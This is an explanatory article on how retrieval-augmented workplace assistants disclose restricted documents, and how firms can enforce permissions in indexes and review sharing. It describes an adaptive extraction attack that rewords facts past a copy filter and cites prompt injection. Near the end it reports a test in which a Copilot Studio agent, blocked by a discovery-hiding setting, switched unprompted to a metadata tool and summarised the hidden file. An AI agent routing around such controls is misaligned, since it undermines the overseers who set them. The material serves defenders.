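# How retrieval-augmented assistants disclose restricted documents: authorization bypass and privilege escalation

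## How the assistant finds documents and where permission is lost

A retrieval-augmented assistant searches a document collection for each question and gives the results to a language model, which uses them to answer. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the technique in 2020 to supply models with facts that their training had missed or that had since changed, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Companies now connect such assistants to their own contracts, budgets and personnel files. Many of these files are restricted to certain readers, but the assistant can disclose their content to other people. This often happens without an attack, because the search picks passages by their relevance to the question without checking the asker's permissions.

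A fictional firm has 200 employees and an assistant that searches 1,000 documents. Mara, an analyst, is allowed to read 50 of them. The other 950 include a plan for laying off staff, which the head of personnel wrote for four people. Mara has never heard of it. She asks the assistant what budget her team will have next year. The plan sets out next year's costs for each team, and its passage on Mara's team matches her question more closely than any other text in the collection.

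### From document to answer

Long before Mara types anything, a program called a crawler collects all 1,000 documents from wherever the firm stores them. It usually does so under its own account, which has to be able to read whatever anybody might later ask about.

A second program cuts each document into chunks, passages that the system can index and retrieve separately. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks blur the central idea of a passage, while small ones break up its meaning. The default chunk size in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. With these settings, a sentence in the middle of the redundancy plan appears in two chunks, and both need the plan's restriction.

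An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The index stores each vector with its text and, usually, the name of the source file.

When Mara's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector *q*. The search compares *q* with the chunk vectors *c*, commonly by cosine similarity:

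sim(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens. The search returns the *k* highest-scoring chunks, called the candidate set. In OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, *k* is 10 by default and at most 50, and each result includes its score and source file. In one of the guide's examples, the best match shares no words with the query, so Mara can reach the redundancy plan without typing "redundancy". Many systems add a reranker, a second model that scores the candidates more precisely and keeps the best few.

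The application puts the surviving chunks and the question into the context, which is the text the language model receives. The model writes an answer, and the application can add citations because it still has a record of which file each chunk came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this traceability as one of the technique's advantages.

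Windley (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Retrieval* that the application, not the user, selects this context. Mara typed one sentence, and the application added ten chunks of 800 tokens each, for a total of 8,000 tokens that she didn't choose and may never see.

### Who may read what

When Mara logs in with a password, the firm authenticates her, meaning it establishes who she is. Whether she may open the redundancy plan is a question of authorization, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines in one sense as "the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects". An assistant that requires a login but then searches every document for every user never checks what each user is authorized to read.

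Such decisions are usually recorded in an access control list, which is attached to a document or folder and names the people and groups who may read it. The plan's list holds four names. Maintaining individual names would be too much work for most files, so their lists hold groups, such as "Analysts" or "All employees", and Mara gets most of her 50 documents through groups. Groups may contain other groups, and a folder may pass its list down to the files inside. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes this layered arrangement in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and warns that search indexes and retrieval layers do not natively interpret it. A chunk's text contains none of this information, so to decide whether Mara may read the chunk, a program has to go from the chunk to its document, from there to the list (perhaps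 the folder's), and through the groups on the list to Mara.

Two access-control principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) apply directly to the assistant. The first is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. Under this rule, nobody can read a chunk that has lost its access list. The second, complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The system must therefore check Mara's authority when the assistant fetches a chunk for her, just as it must when she opens the file.

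### The condition a correct assistant meets

Write *R*(*u*) for the set of chunks that user *u* may read, according to the permissions in force at the source when the assistant answers. Write *K*(*q*, *u*) for the chunks in the context when *u* asks *q*. A correct assistant then satisfies

*K*(*q*, *u*) ⊆ *R*(*u*)

for every user and every question: each chunk in the context belongs to the set the user may read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, put the same requirement as a rule for selecting documents *d* from a collection *D*:

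{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ ∧ *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here θ is a minimum relevance score and *P* is the authorization policy. The sign ∧ means "and", so even a high relevance score cannot override a denial.

Mara sees only the answer, but the condition applies to the context because the model may leak any of it, as Arceo and Narsing assume in their design. The model can also leak content without quoting it, so Xu and colleagues count reconstructing protected content as disclosure, as well as releasing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that cut verbatim copying of 20 tokens or more to zero. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts in three queries. The model in that test, Qwen3-8B, is small, but any model could get a fact past the filter by rewording it, because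 the filter looked for copied wording. Engineers disagree about whether to filter before or after the search, but on either view the forbidden chunk must be excluded before the model reads the context.

An assistant that retrieves nothing satisfies the condition, so it must be paired with a requirement that useful, permitted chunks reach the context. The condition covers only the text in the context, so a citation panel can still show Mara the title of a file whose text she never received. It also doesn't cover facts the model learned in its original training, which Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude from their guarantee. Finally, it defines permission by the access control lists, even where those lists are wrong.

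### Why similarity search cannot supply the missing check

The cosine formula takes *q* and *c* as inputs, but not the user *u*. The embedding model computes *c* from the chunk's text alone, so the vector stays the same when the head of personnel removes a name from the plan's list. The same question therefore produces the same candidates for Mara, the chief executive and a new temp, although *R*(*u*) may differ for each of them. Arceo and Narsing observe that keyword search and hybrids of keyword and vector search also rank by relevance alone.

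A stricter relevance threshold can even make things worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the plan's chunk scores 0.86 against Mara's question and the best document she may read, last year's budget guidelines, scores 0.79. Raising θ to 0.80 excludes the guidelines and keeps the plan. Confidential documents often cover the subjects staff ask about, such as pay, teams and budgets. Windley gives a similar case, in which a junior analyst's innocuous question retrieves documents about executive pay or mergers.

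Arceo and Narsing measured leakage with and without a permission check, using three synthetic tenants (customers or departments whose data must stay separate in a shared system). The finance, engineering and legal tenants had 100 documents each, and in 300 probes a user from one tenant asked for another's material. Without the check, 98 to 100 percent of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk; with it, none did. The probes asked for forbidden material, which a working search should find, so the 98 to 100 percent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions would leak documents in a real firm. It does show that nothing else in the pipeline blocked the leaks. In a separate test, which used artificial vectors that made the tenants' documents nearly alike (similarity of about 0.95), retrieval without the check leaked on 52 percent of queries.

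*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) defines two rates for this kind of leak. The query violation rate is the share of queries that return at least one unauthorized document, and the unauthorized chunk rate is the share of returned chunks that are unauthorized. If one of Mara's ten chunks comes from the redundancy plan, her question counts as a violation in the first rate, but only 10 percent of its chunks count as unauthorized in the second. The first rate matters more for a secret like the plan, since one chunk is enough to reveal it.

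The usual repair is to store permissions beside each vector and filter on them. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* accordingly makes authorized results depend on permission data that the index receives along with the documents. Some researchers have instead tried to write the permissions into the vectors themselves. In one design that Nouyep and colleagues analyse, the system appends to every vector an extra block, an anchor, which is specific to an access policy and which a factor *M* scales up. Let *s* be the ordinary similarity, somewhere between −1 and 1. If the anchors of different policies are at right angles to each other, then

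- a chunk under the user's own policy scores (*s* + *M*²) / (1 + *M*²)
- a chunk under any other policy scores *s* / (1 + *M*²)

The numerator is at least *M*² − 1 for a chunk under the user's own policy and at most 1 for a chunk under any other policy, so once *M*² exceeds 2, every chunk under the user's policy ranks above all the others. Similarity can therefore reflect permission if someone has encoded the permission in the vectors. But this ranking doesn't exclude chunks under other policies. If a search returns ten results and the user is permitted to see only eight chunks, the last two results will come from other policies unless another control blocks them. Nouyep and colleagues also found that a user who obtains a few hundred matching pairs of original and transformed vectors can recover the original vectors from the protected ones.

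### Oversharing, authorization bypass and privilege escalation

Suppose the assistant's answer to Mara mentions that her team will lose three posts, and the firm wants to know what failed to keep the plan from her. Saltzer and Schroeder call a release of information unauthorized when whoever controls the information did not want it released, and they add that the release may also break the rules the system is supposed to enforce. A disclosure can therefore go against the controller's wishes without breaking those rules.

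In oversharing, the recorded permissions grant access that the document's owner never intended. For example, the head of personnel may have saved the plan in a folder whose access list includes "All employees", so that 200 people can open a document meant for four. The assistant has followed the recorded permissions, and the condition *K* ⊆ *R* holds. Microsoft warns of this in its deployment guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for workplace documents, which surfaces what users already have permission to access. Without the assistant, Mara would have had to find the folder by chance. With it, according to Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, such content surfaces as soon as a question matches it. The list itself needs correcting, because a permission filter would only apply the same wrong list.

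In an authorization bypass, the system discloses something that the recorded permissions deny the user. The plan's access list correctly names four people, not including Mara, but she gets the text anyway, perhaps because the index never received the list. If she tries to open the original file, the document store denies her access. Trying to open the file is a quick way to tell a bypass from oversharing, as long as nobody has changed the list in the meantime.

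In privilege escalation, a user gains the access of another identity. If a bug ties Mara's session to the head of personnel's account, every permission check runs correctly but for the wrong person, so Mara can get at everything the head of personnel may read, including the plan. This escalation is vertical because that identity has more power than hers. It would be horizontal if the bug gave her the session of a peer, such as an analyst in another team. The search log can help reveal this if it records whose identity the search used.

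Bypass and escalation can overlap. If one chunk has lost its access list, Mara can read that passage but doesn't gain anyone else's permissions. When an assistant runs every search under its own account, which can read every document, she effectively gains that account's access. That is escalation, and each time the assistant shows her a restricted document, it is also a bypass. The formal weakness categories that security teams use divide these cases differently.

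### The confused deputy

An assistant whose account can read every document is an example of an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

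According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program with wide access that uses it on behalf of someone with narrower access. In Mara's firm, the assistant's account can read 1,000 documents and Mara can read 50. If the search checks only the account's permissions, it can answer her questions from 950 documents that the firm denies her. Arceo and Narsing find the same pattern in agents, which are assistants that call other software as tools. The agent calls the tool with its own credentials, where the user's authorization should have applied.

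At Tymshare, the compiler's user had to name the billing file, but Mara doesn't have to name any file because the search chooses the documents. Nobody has to trick this deputy, though an attacker can try. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls language models "inherently confusable" because they enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. For retrieval, that rule is the membership test *c* ∈ *R*(*u*). An instruction in the prompt not to reveal confidential information is no substitute, and Windley rejects it because the model already has the text by then.

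### Where permission can drop out

Between the firm's file store and Mara's screen there are six points at which the plan's restriction can fail.

| Point in the pipeline | How permission is lost | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| The shared library, before anyone connects it | The recorded list is wider than the owner intended | The plan sits in a folder open to "All employees" |
| Copying permissions into the index | The copy is missing, incomplete or out of date | The plan's chunks arrive without the four names |
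| The search itself | The permission check is absent or comes too late | The plan ranks first and goes straight into the context |
| Later retrieval steps | The first search has a check and a follow-up fetch has none | A permitted memo links to the plan, and the assistant loads it |
| The identity behind the search | The assistant uses an authority other than the asker's | The search runs under the account that reads all 1,000 documents |
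| Citations, metadata and redacted answers | Details around the text give away its content | The source list shows the title of the redundancy plan |

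## Reviewing the shared library before it is connected

A permission check enforces the existing access lists, so a firm should find out what those lists grant before a crawler collects the files. Over the years, the lists come to grant more access through many small decisions, most of them reasonable at the time.

Company-wide groups widen access to files fastest. In SharePoint, a site's owner can make the site public, which opens it to everyone in the organisation. Granting access to the built-in group "Everyone except external users" has the same effect. Microsoft's training video on oversharing also warns about other large groups. Many of these have dynamic membership, meaning that software adds people by a rule such as "works in the London office", so more people can gain access to a file without anyone changing the file or its permissions.

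In guidance for SharePoint administrators from 2024, Microsoft observed that staff don't always pay attention to the permissions a file will inherit from the folder they upload it to, and that some prefer sharing with large groups to naming individuals. Access also outlasts the work that justified it, as Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, points out. An analyst who joined a merger project for two months may still be able to read its folder three years later, and since nothing breaks, nobody notices. (Schafer's company sells assessments of readiness for Copilot.)

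Custom assistants are a newer way for restricted documents to be disclosed. An employee who builds one in Microsoft 365 can upload files for it to answer from, and Microsoft warns that anyone with access to the assistant can see responses based on those files. Suppose a personnel manager uploads the redundancy plan to a "team planning" assistant and shares that assistant with 30 managers. The original plan's access list still has four names, but 30 more people can now get answers from a copy. Microsoft says people who use a shared assistant don't get access to its maker's mailbox, and a maker who knows this could easily assume that uploaded files are protected too.

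### A company-wide link to the redundancy plan

Sharing links are the easiest way to widen a document's access list by accident. The head of personnel wants to show the plan to a colleague and creates a link for everyone in the company to avoid typing a name. In the fictional firm's file store, such a link immediately gives all employees access. The number of people who may read the plan rises from 4 to 200, and the number of documents Mara may read rises from 50 to 51, even though nobody sends her the link.

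The firm then connects the assistant, which copies the plan's permissions correctly. When Mara, one of the people the plan is about, asks about next year's budget, the permission check lets a passage from the plan through, and the assistant discloses it to her.

SharePoint treats these links more strictly. According to Microsoft, creating a link doesn't give anyone access by itself. A person has to receive the link and click on it before the file appears in that person's searches and in Copilot. But a link sent by email or chat activates automatically for up to 100 individual recipients. If the head of personnel emails it to 40 team leaders, the plan has 44 readers, including any who never opened the message. Access granted to a group also takes effect without a click. A Microsoft employee confirmed in an online discussion (Microsoft, 2025) that Copilot returns content open to "Everyone except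 external users" unless an administrator has hidden it. A reviewer therefore has to know how the file store treats links, or the count of readers will be wrong by a factor of four or five in a case like this one.

Administrators can also make company-wide links expire. Microsoft introduced this option in March 2026 (*Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, 2026), but it has no effect until an administrator configures it.

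### Why nobody has to look for the file

Mara didn't need to know the plan existed, because a question about her budget was enough to find it. Microsoft's video shows a similar case. A saleswoman, Adele Vance, asks Copilot for the 2025 product plans because customers are pressing her for news. Copilot returns several confidential documents and mentions a project code-named Thunderbolt. She then accepts its suggested follow-up question about Thunderbolt and gets the detailed specifications and prices. The scene is staged, but it shows how one answer can supply a name that someone would otherwise have needed to search.

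### What is known about real cases

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, Fortune, December 2026) describes a comedy sketch that closely resembles Mara's story. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it tells her, from a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", that her job ends in February. John also quotes Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Bargury says the company has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access, but he gives no number and names no customer. He also doesn't distinguish files whose access lists were too broad from files whose lists should have kept those employees out.

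*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. The survey, which Censuswide conducted for Syskit between May and July 2026, did not count disclosures. It found that 76 percent had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, while 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions first. The rest had done a partial review or none, so "skip" in the title is too strong for some of them. Of the organisations surveyed, 41 percent had SharePoint sites open to all staff and 33 percent had files shared with "Everyone".

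Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) presents another pair of survey answers as a sign of misplaced confidence. Ninety-one percent of respondents trust AI to surface only what users are authorized to see, yet 58 percent admit that confidential content is accessible to departments that shouldn't see it. Both can be true. An assistant that follows the access lists perfectly will surface only authorized content, but some of that content will be confidential if the lists are too broad.

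The other survey, by CoreView, questioned 279 decision-makers, 86 percent of them in the United States. *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (CoreView, 2026) reports that 66 percent had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over worries about confidential SharePoint data. According to the same release, 73 percent are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead gives 73 percent as the share of delaying organisations that cited this concern as their reason, though both versions of the figure measure worry rather than actual disclosure.

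Syskit and CoreView have an interest in alarming results because both sell tools for governing Microsoft 365, and CoreView's release promotes its SharePoint product by name. Syskit's most alarming figure is that 90 percent of organisations had an incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access within two years. That figure includes suspected incidents. Only 39 percent had confirmed one, and the incidents did not have to involve an assistant. The surveys make it plausible that over-wide access is common in large organisations, but how often this leads an assistant to disclose restricted documents is unknown.

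### "It only shows what you could already open"

Microsoft's position is that Copilot adds no access, so the access lists need fixing. There are good reasons for this position. Mara could have opened the plan the day before the firm bought the assistant, and a correct list would protect the plan from a nosy colleague as well as from Copilot. If the assistant overrode the lists based on guesses about what each owner intended, it would also withhold files that people need for their work.

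The usual reply is that the assistant follows the permissions but changes their consequences. Bargury argues that companies relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Toni Frankola, Syskit's chief executive, makes much the same point. Both have something to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on their word, since Microsoft acknowledges in its own guidance that Copilot may draw on "broadly shared files that the user is unaware of".

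Some invented figures illustrate the size of the change. The company-wide link gave 196 people unintended access to the plan. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on it during a year, about 0.2 people would be expected to find it (196 × 0.001). If 30 percent of the 196 ask the assistant something that brings up the plan, that number rises to about 59 (196 × 0.3), although the access list is the same. A firm might reasonably have put off cleaning up its old links at 0.2, but not at 59, whether or not security teams would call the result a vulnerability.

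### The review in order

The review starts with an inventory of who can read each document. The reviewer has to expand every group, including nested groups, and add anyone who gets access through the folder or an active link. People who could still activate a link belong in a separate column, as do the users of any custom assistant that holds a copy. For the redundancy plan, the inventory would show that 200 people can read a document intended for four.

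This review can be slow. In the Syskit survey, 83 percent of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4 percent could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer. Ready-made reports may also miss the oldest problems. The reports in Microsoft's 2024 guidance covered broad sharing over the previous 28 days, so they would catch the head of personnel's new link but miss one from a project that ended in 2021. The same guidance suggests finding inactive sites and restricting or deleting them, which avoids reviewing their contents file by file.

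Reviewers can't examine everything at once, so they next rank documents by sensitivity and number of readers. Multiplying the two gives a workable order as long as harmless material has a sensitivity of zero. If the firm rates sensitivity from 0 to 5, the plan scores 5 × 200 = 1,000, a folder of supplier contracts with 60 readers scores 3 × 60 = 180, and a salary file with six readers scores 5 × 6 = 30. The canteen menu has 200 readers and scores 0. If the scale began at 1, the menu would score 200 and rank above the contracts.

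The reviewer then asks the owners, starting from the top, who is supposed to have access, because an administrator can see that 200 people can read the plan but not that its author meant it for four. An administrator also cannot always tell when broad access is deliberate, and Schafer warns that removing access without knowing the reason can interrupt legitimate work. Reviews seem to stall at this step. CoreView found that 63 percent of organisations defer or limit access reviews because they take too long, and that 46 percent struggle to get employees to complete them. In Syskit's survey, 47 percent named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. Where there is no owner, the firm has to appoint someone to decide who should have access, and it can close the site until that person decides.

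Once the owners have answered, the firm can split libraries that serve several audiences. If the redundancy plan and the holiday request form are in the same folder, no single access list suits both. Moving the plan to a personnel site with a narrow access list also protects confidential files saved there later, because they will inherit that list. The firm should split libraries before removing broad grants, because taking "All employees" off the mixed folder would cut 200 people off from the holiday form.

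The firm removes the grants last. It deletes the company-wide link, gives the colleague access by name and takes "All employees" off any list where the owner didn't want it. To keep the problem from recurring, Microsoft recommends making links to specific people the default and hiding "Everyone except external users" from the menu staff use to choose whom to share with. For the most dangerous items, which can't wait for the whole sequence, an administrator can apply Microsoft's Restricted Access Control, which immediately limits a site to a chosen group, whatever the older grants allow. Mara's total falls back to 50 documents if the change also reaches the assistant's index.

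Some firms also label confidential files and set the assistant to ignore them. This is a useful second barrier, but it can fail even when the permissions work. John recounts that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a code error that had let Copilot Chat summarize emails with confidential labels despite policies meant to block it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error didn't show them to strangers.

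### Hiding a site while the review goes on

Reviewing thousands of sites can take months, and firms often want the assistant sooner. Microsoft offers two ways to hide unreviewed material in the meantime. With Restricted SharePoint Search, an administrator lists up to 100 sites that search and Copilot may use. Restricted Content Discovery instead hides sites that an administrator selects.

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes the second setting as a way to gain time while a firm corrects its permissions. The setting removes a site from company-wide search and from Copilot but leaves its permissions unchanged, so anyone with access can still open the files or search from within the site. On sites with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot. Hiding too much also makes Copilot's answers worse because Copilot has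 less to draw on. Files that a user had recently opened could originally still appear, but Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was removing this exception.

*Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) summarizes a test of the setting that Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov published in November 2026. They hid a SharePoint site containing two Word documents, then used an account with full access to both to search for a distinctive keyword from one of them. Company-wide search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search found nothing, as Microsoft promises.

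They then put the question to a custom agent they had built in Copilot Studio, with the site as its knowledge source. The agent tried a keyword search, a search by meaning and several variations, all without results. Without being told to, it then switched to a tool that filters files by metadata and listed the site's files by modification date. The list included the hidden file, which the agent read and summarized with citations.

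Kusenberg and Karafilov note that the agent bypassed no permission, because the account was allowed to open the file. They found that hiding a file does not control who can open it. If all 200 employees still have permission to read a hidden personnel site, any of them might be able to read it through an agent of this type, though the two testers didn't try this with ordinary staff accounts. Their site was also unusually easy because the agent had only two files to choose from. In a library of 50,000 documents, it would have had to guess which to open. Heil recommends correcting the permissions and using Restricted Access Control for sites that must stay closed.

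### Separate indexes or one index with filters

If the firm splits the library, it also has to decide whether to split the index. It can build a separate index for each audience, so that Mara's questions search only documents for analysts, or it can keep one index and filter by permission.

Separate indexes need more storage because a document with several audiences must be in several indexes. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a million Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles (groups of people with the same permissions, such as "Analysts"). One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index. People can hold several roles, though, and building an index for every combination that occurred took up to 408 times the storage for only slightly faster searches.

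A shared index costs search effort instead. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the extra work as an inflation factor:

λ = (items in the index) / (items in the index that the role may read)

If all documents are the same length, λ for Mara is 1,000 / 50 = 20. A system that discards forbidden results after searching has to gather about 200 candidates to be reasonably sure of finding ten that she may read. The chief executive may read nearly everything, so λ is close to 1 and a shared index wastes almost nothing. Han and colleagues therefore recommend separate indexes for people with narrow access and a shared, filtered index for people with broad access.

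Mixed designs do better than either extreme in some organisations. Zhong and colleagues' system groups documents that the same roles can read into common indexes, and stores some documents in more than one index. When the simulated roles formed a clear hierarchy and the average user could read 3.6 percent of the documents, the system answered up to six times faster than the shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. When permissions were assigned at random, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage. Real permissions may look more like the random case after years of ad hoc sharing, so a firm that cleans up its permissions first may also get a faster index.

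Both papers measure speed, storage and the completeness of results. Neither compares how often the designs leak, but the risks differ. If a programmer forgets the filter on a shared index, Mara can reach all 1,000 documents. An index that holds only analysts' documents contains nothing forbidden to her, even without a filter, but sending her question to the personnel index by mistake would expose all of that index. Separate indexes also create more copies to delete when a document becomes restricted. For a firm like Mara's, a sensible compromise is a separate index for the few collections with a small, stable audience, such as personnel and legal files, and a shared index with filters for the rest.

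The review is necessary with either design. If the redundancy plan still has its company-wide link, the program that builds separate indexes will put the plan in the index for all employees.

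## Copying permissions into the index and keeping them current

The assistant's index is a separate copy, so it doesn't change when the firm corrects the redundancy plan's access list in its file store. The index also contained no permissions at first. The crawler's account could open all 1,000 documents, but the crawler copied only their text. Unless a programmer also has it fetch each document's access list, nothing in the index marks passages from the redundancy plan as restricted.

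*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) observes that vector databases have no access-control model, so teams usually write the check into their application. In its simulation of typical bugs in such checks, 2 of 1,000 queries leaked. Some search services now enforce permissions themselves, but only those that someone has copied into the index.

### Microsoft's design for SharePoint

In April 2026 Microsoft described a pipeline its engineers had built for a customer with highly sensitive SharePoint files. The pipeline copies each file's permissions into Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service. Its crawler uses a permission called Sites.Selected, which lets it access only the sites that administrators individually approve. Microsoft warns against the common alternative, Sites.Read.All, which gives the crawler access to every site in the organisation.

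For each document, the pipeline first requests the list of permissions from Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data. From each entry it takes the user or group and records the object ID, a fixed code that Microsoft's account directory gives to every user and group. It then writes these codes onto the chunks in two fields, one for allowed users and one for allowed groups. When someone asks a question, the application adds a filter with that person's object ID and groups. Let *U*(*c*) be the users on chunk *c*, *A*(*c*) the groups on it, and *G*(*u*) all the groups that user *u* belongs to. The search may return the chunk if

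*u* ∈ *U*(*c*) or *G*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*c*) ≠ ∅

so either a personal grant or one shared group is enough. The redundancy plan's chunks carry four user codes and no groups. Mara's code is not among the four, and the search leaves the plan out.

The published code is a sketch, and anyone who copies it should compare it with what SharePoint returns. According to Microsoft's *Permission resource type*, a sharing link for specific people stores their names in a field the code doesn't read. The code would also skip SharePoint's own site groups and "Everyone except external users", which appear in a response that Jain Harshita (2026) asks about in *Microsoft Graph API for Sharepoint groups or users*. These gaps only hide documents from people who are allowed to read them. But the code also doesn't copy a permission's expiry date, if it has one, so if a colleague's access to the plan ends at noon, the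 index will still allow it until the next sync.

### Groups and identifiers

Suppose Mara belongs to the group "Analysts", which belongs to "Finance staff", and only "Finance staff" can read the budget guidelines. A program that checks only her direct memberships will wrongly hide the guidelines from her.

When the pipeline copies the permission list, the better choice for most firms is to store each group's code on the chunk and look up the user's groups when a question arrives. If Mara leaves the finance department, a fresh lookup ends her access as soon as the directory changes, without a change to the index. If the pipeline instead expanded every group into individual names, each transfer or new hire would make the copies wrong, and the lists would grow long. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce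 entries beyond that limit.

Applications often read a user's groups from the login token, a signed record that the directory issues when the user signs in. Microsoft puts at most 200 groups into the most common kind of token. If a user has more, the token lists none of them and only indicates that there were too many, so the application has to request the full list, including nested groups, from Microsoft Graph. The token also doesn't reflect changes to the user's groups after it is issued.

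Microsoft warned in April that ignoring group expansion leads to "silent overexposure". If an access list only grants access, ignoring group expansion is more likely to hide documents from permitted readers than to expose them. Overexposure becomes a real risk when the list also excludes groups.

Names and email addresses make poor identifiers because they can later belong to someone else, whereas an object ID stays with the original account. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, nevertheless matches users by email in its managed retrieval service, Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* tells customers to watch for addresses that are reassigned after someone leaves. If the head of personnel resigned and a new employee with the same name received the old address, the index would let the newcomer retrieve the redundancy plan.

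### How a copied list goes wrong

The index has no folder hierarchy, so the pipeline must determine whether each file uses its own access list or an inherited one. Suppose the redundancy plan has its own list of four people but sits in a folder open to "All employees". A pipeline that combines the two lists gives all 200 employees access to the plan. A pipeline that copies only permissions set directly on files hides every file that inherits its permissions.

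Later changes to a folder's permissions are easy to miss. Microsoft also offers a ready-made SharePoint indexer, which since its May 2026 preview version has picked up permission changes on files that have their own permission lists. It doesn't automatically pick up changes to a site, library or folder from which files inherit their permissions. If the firm removes "All employees" from a shared folder, as a review of the library may well require, the next scheduled run leaves the old grant on the inheriting files, and an administrator has to request a permission resync. For a folder of 300 files with 12 chunks each, that means updating 3,600 records.

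Copying permissions into the index can also lose exclusions. Some systems let an owner allow a group and deny one of its members. AWS copies both kinds of entry, and a denial overrides a grant. Microsoft's two fields hold only grants. If a source allows "Analysts" but denies Mara because of a conflict of interest, copying only the grant gives her access. The pipeline could instead list every analyst except Mara, but then it would have to update the list whenever an analyst joins or leaves.

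Chunking a document can also lose its permissions. In Microsoft's indexer, the usual setting for copying permissions from a file to its index record has no effect when the index holds only chunks. The programmer must map the permissions onto every chunk separately, or the chunks' permission fields stay empty. Whether a chunk without permissions leaks depends on the product. According to Elastic's *How DLS works*, document-level security in the company's content connectors hides a document from everyone if its access field is empty but shows it to everyone if the field is missing. Omitting the field from one of the plan's 12 chunks could therefore show that passage to all 200 employees.

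Elastic also requires customers to enable this security before the first content sync. Anyone who forgets has to delete the indexed documents and start again.

Some sources have no permissions to copy. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, customers supply the access lists for files in Amazon's S3 storage, either in one central file, in a metadata file beside each document, or both. The metadata file takes precedence, so a central rule that denies Mara the personnel folder has no effect on a document whose metadata file allows her. If uploaders can write these metadata files, they can decide who reads a document, perhaps without realising it. AWS can't catch a mistake with a live check, because for S3 the supplied list is the only record of who may read what. A firm should let uploaders propose permissions but have a trusted program or the document's owner set them.

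Language models can also propose labels. In the clinic scenario of *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a model reads each document once and assigns it a sensitivity level and the roles that may receive it. From then on, ordinary code enforces the label predictably, even if the label is wrong.

### Documents that mix open and restricted passages

Document-level permissions can be too coarse. If a budget memo meant for all staff has one paragraph about planned redundancies, giving all staff access to the memo exposes that paragraph, but restricting the memo hides the budget from people who need it. For such cases, Mu and colleagues describe a move from document-level control towards filtering individual fields and entities, such as names or salaries.

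Labelling each chunk separately helps only if the cuts fall in the right places. Because neighbouring chunks overlap, a boundary between open and restricted text can fall inside two of them, and both then contain some of each. The safe rule is that only people who may read every passage in a chunk may read the chunk:

*R*(chunk) = *R*(passage 1) ∩ *R*(passage 2) ∩ …

This hides some open text, so it is better to split the document exactly at the boundary, with no overlap. Someone still has to find the boundary, and a paragraph that everyone thought was harmless may mention "the three posts". Where the owner can do it, moving the restricted paragraph into its own file is simpler and lets the ordinary access list protect it.

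### How long a revoked reader keeps access

Permissions copied into the index don't reflect later changes until the next sync. If the pipeline syncs every 24 hours, a reader who loses access to a document just after a sync can still retrieve it through the assistant for nearly 24 hours. The average delay is 12 hours if revocations are spread evenly over the day. A cache that stores permissions or search results for an hour can add up to another hour, raising the maximum to 25 hours. If one nightly sync fails unnoticed, the maximum without the cache rises to 48 hours.

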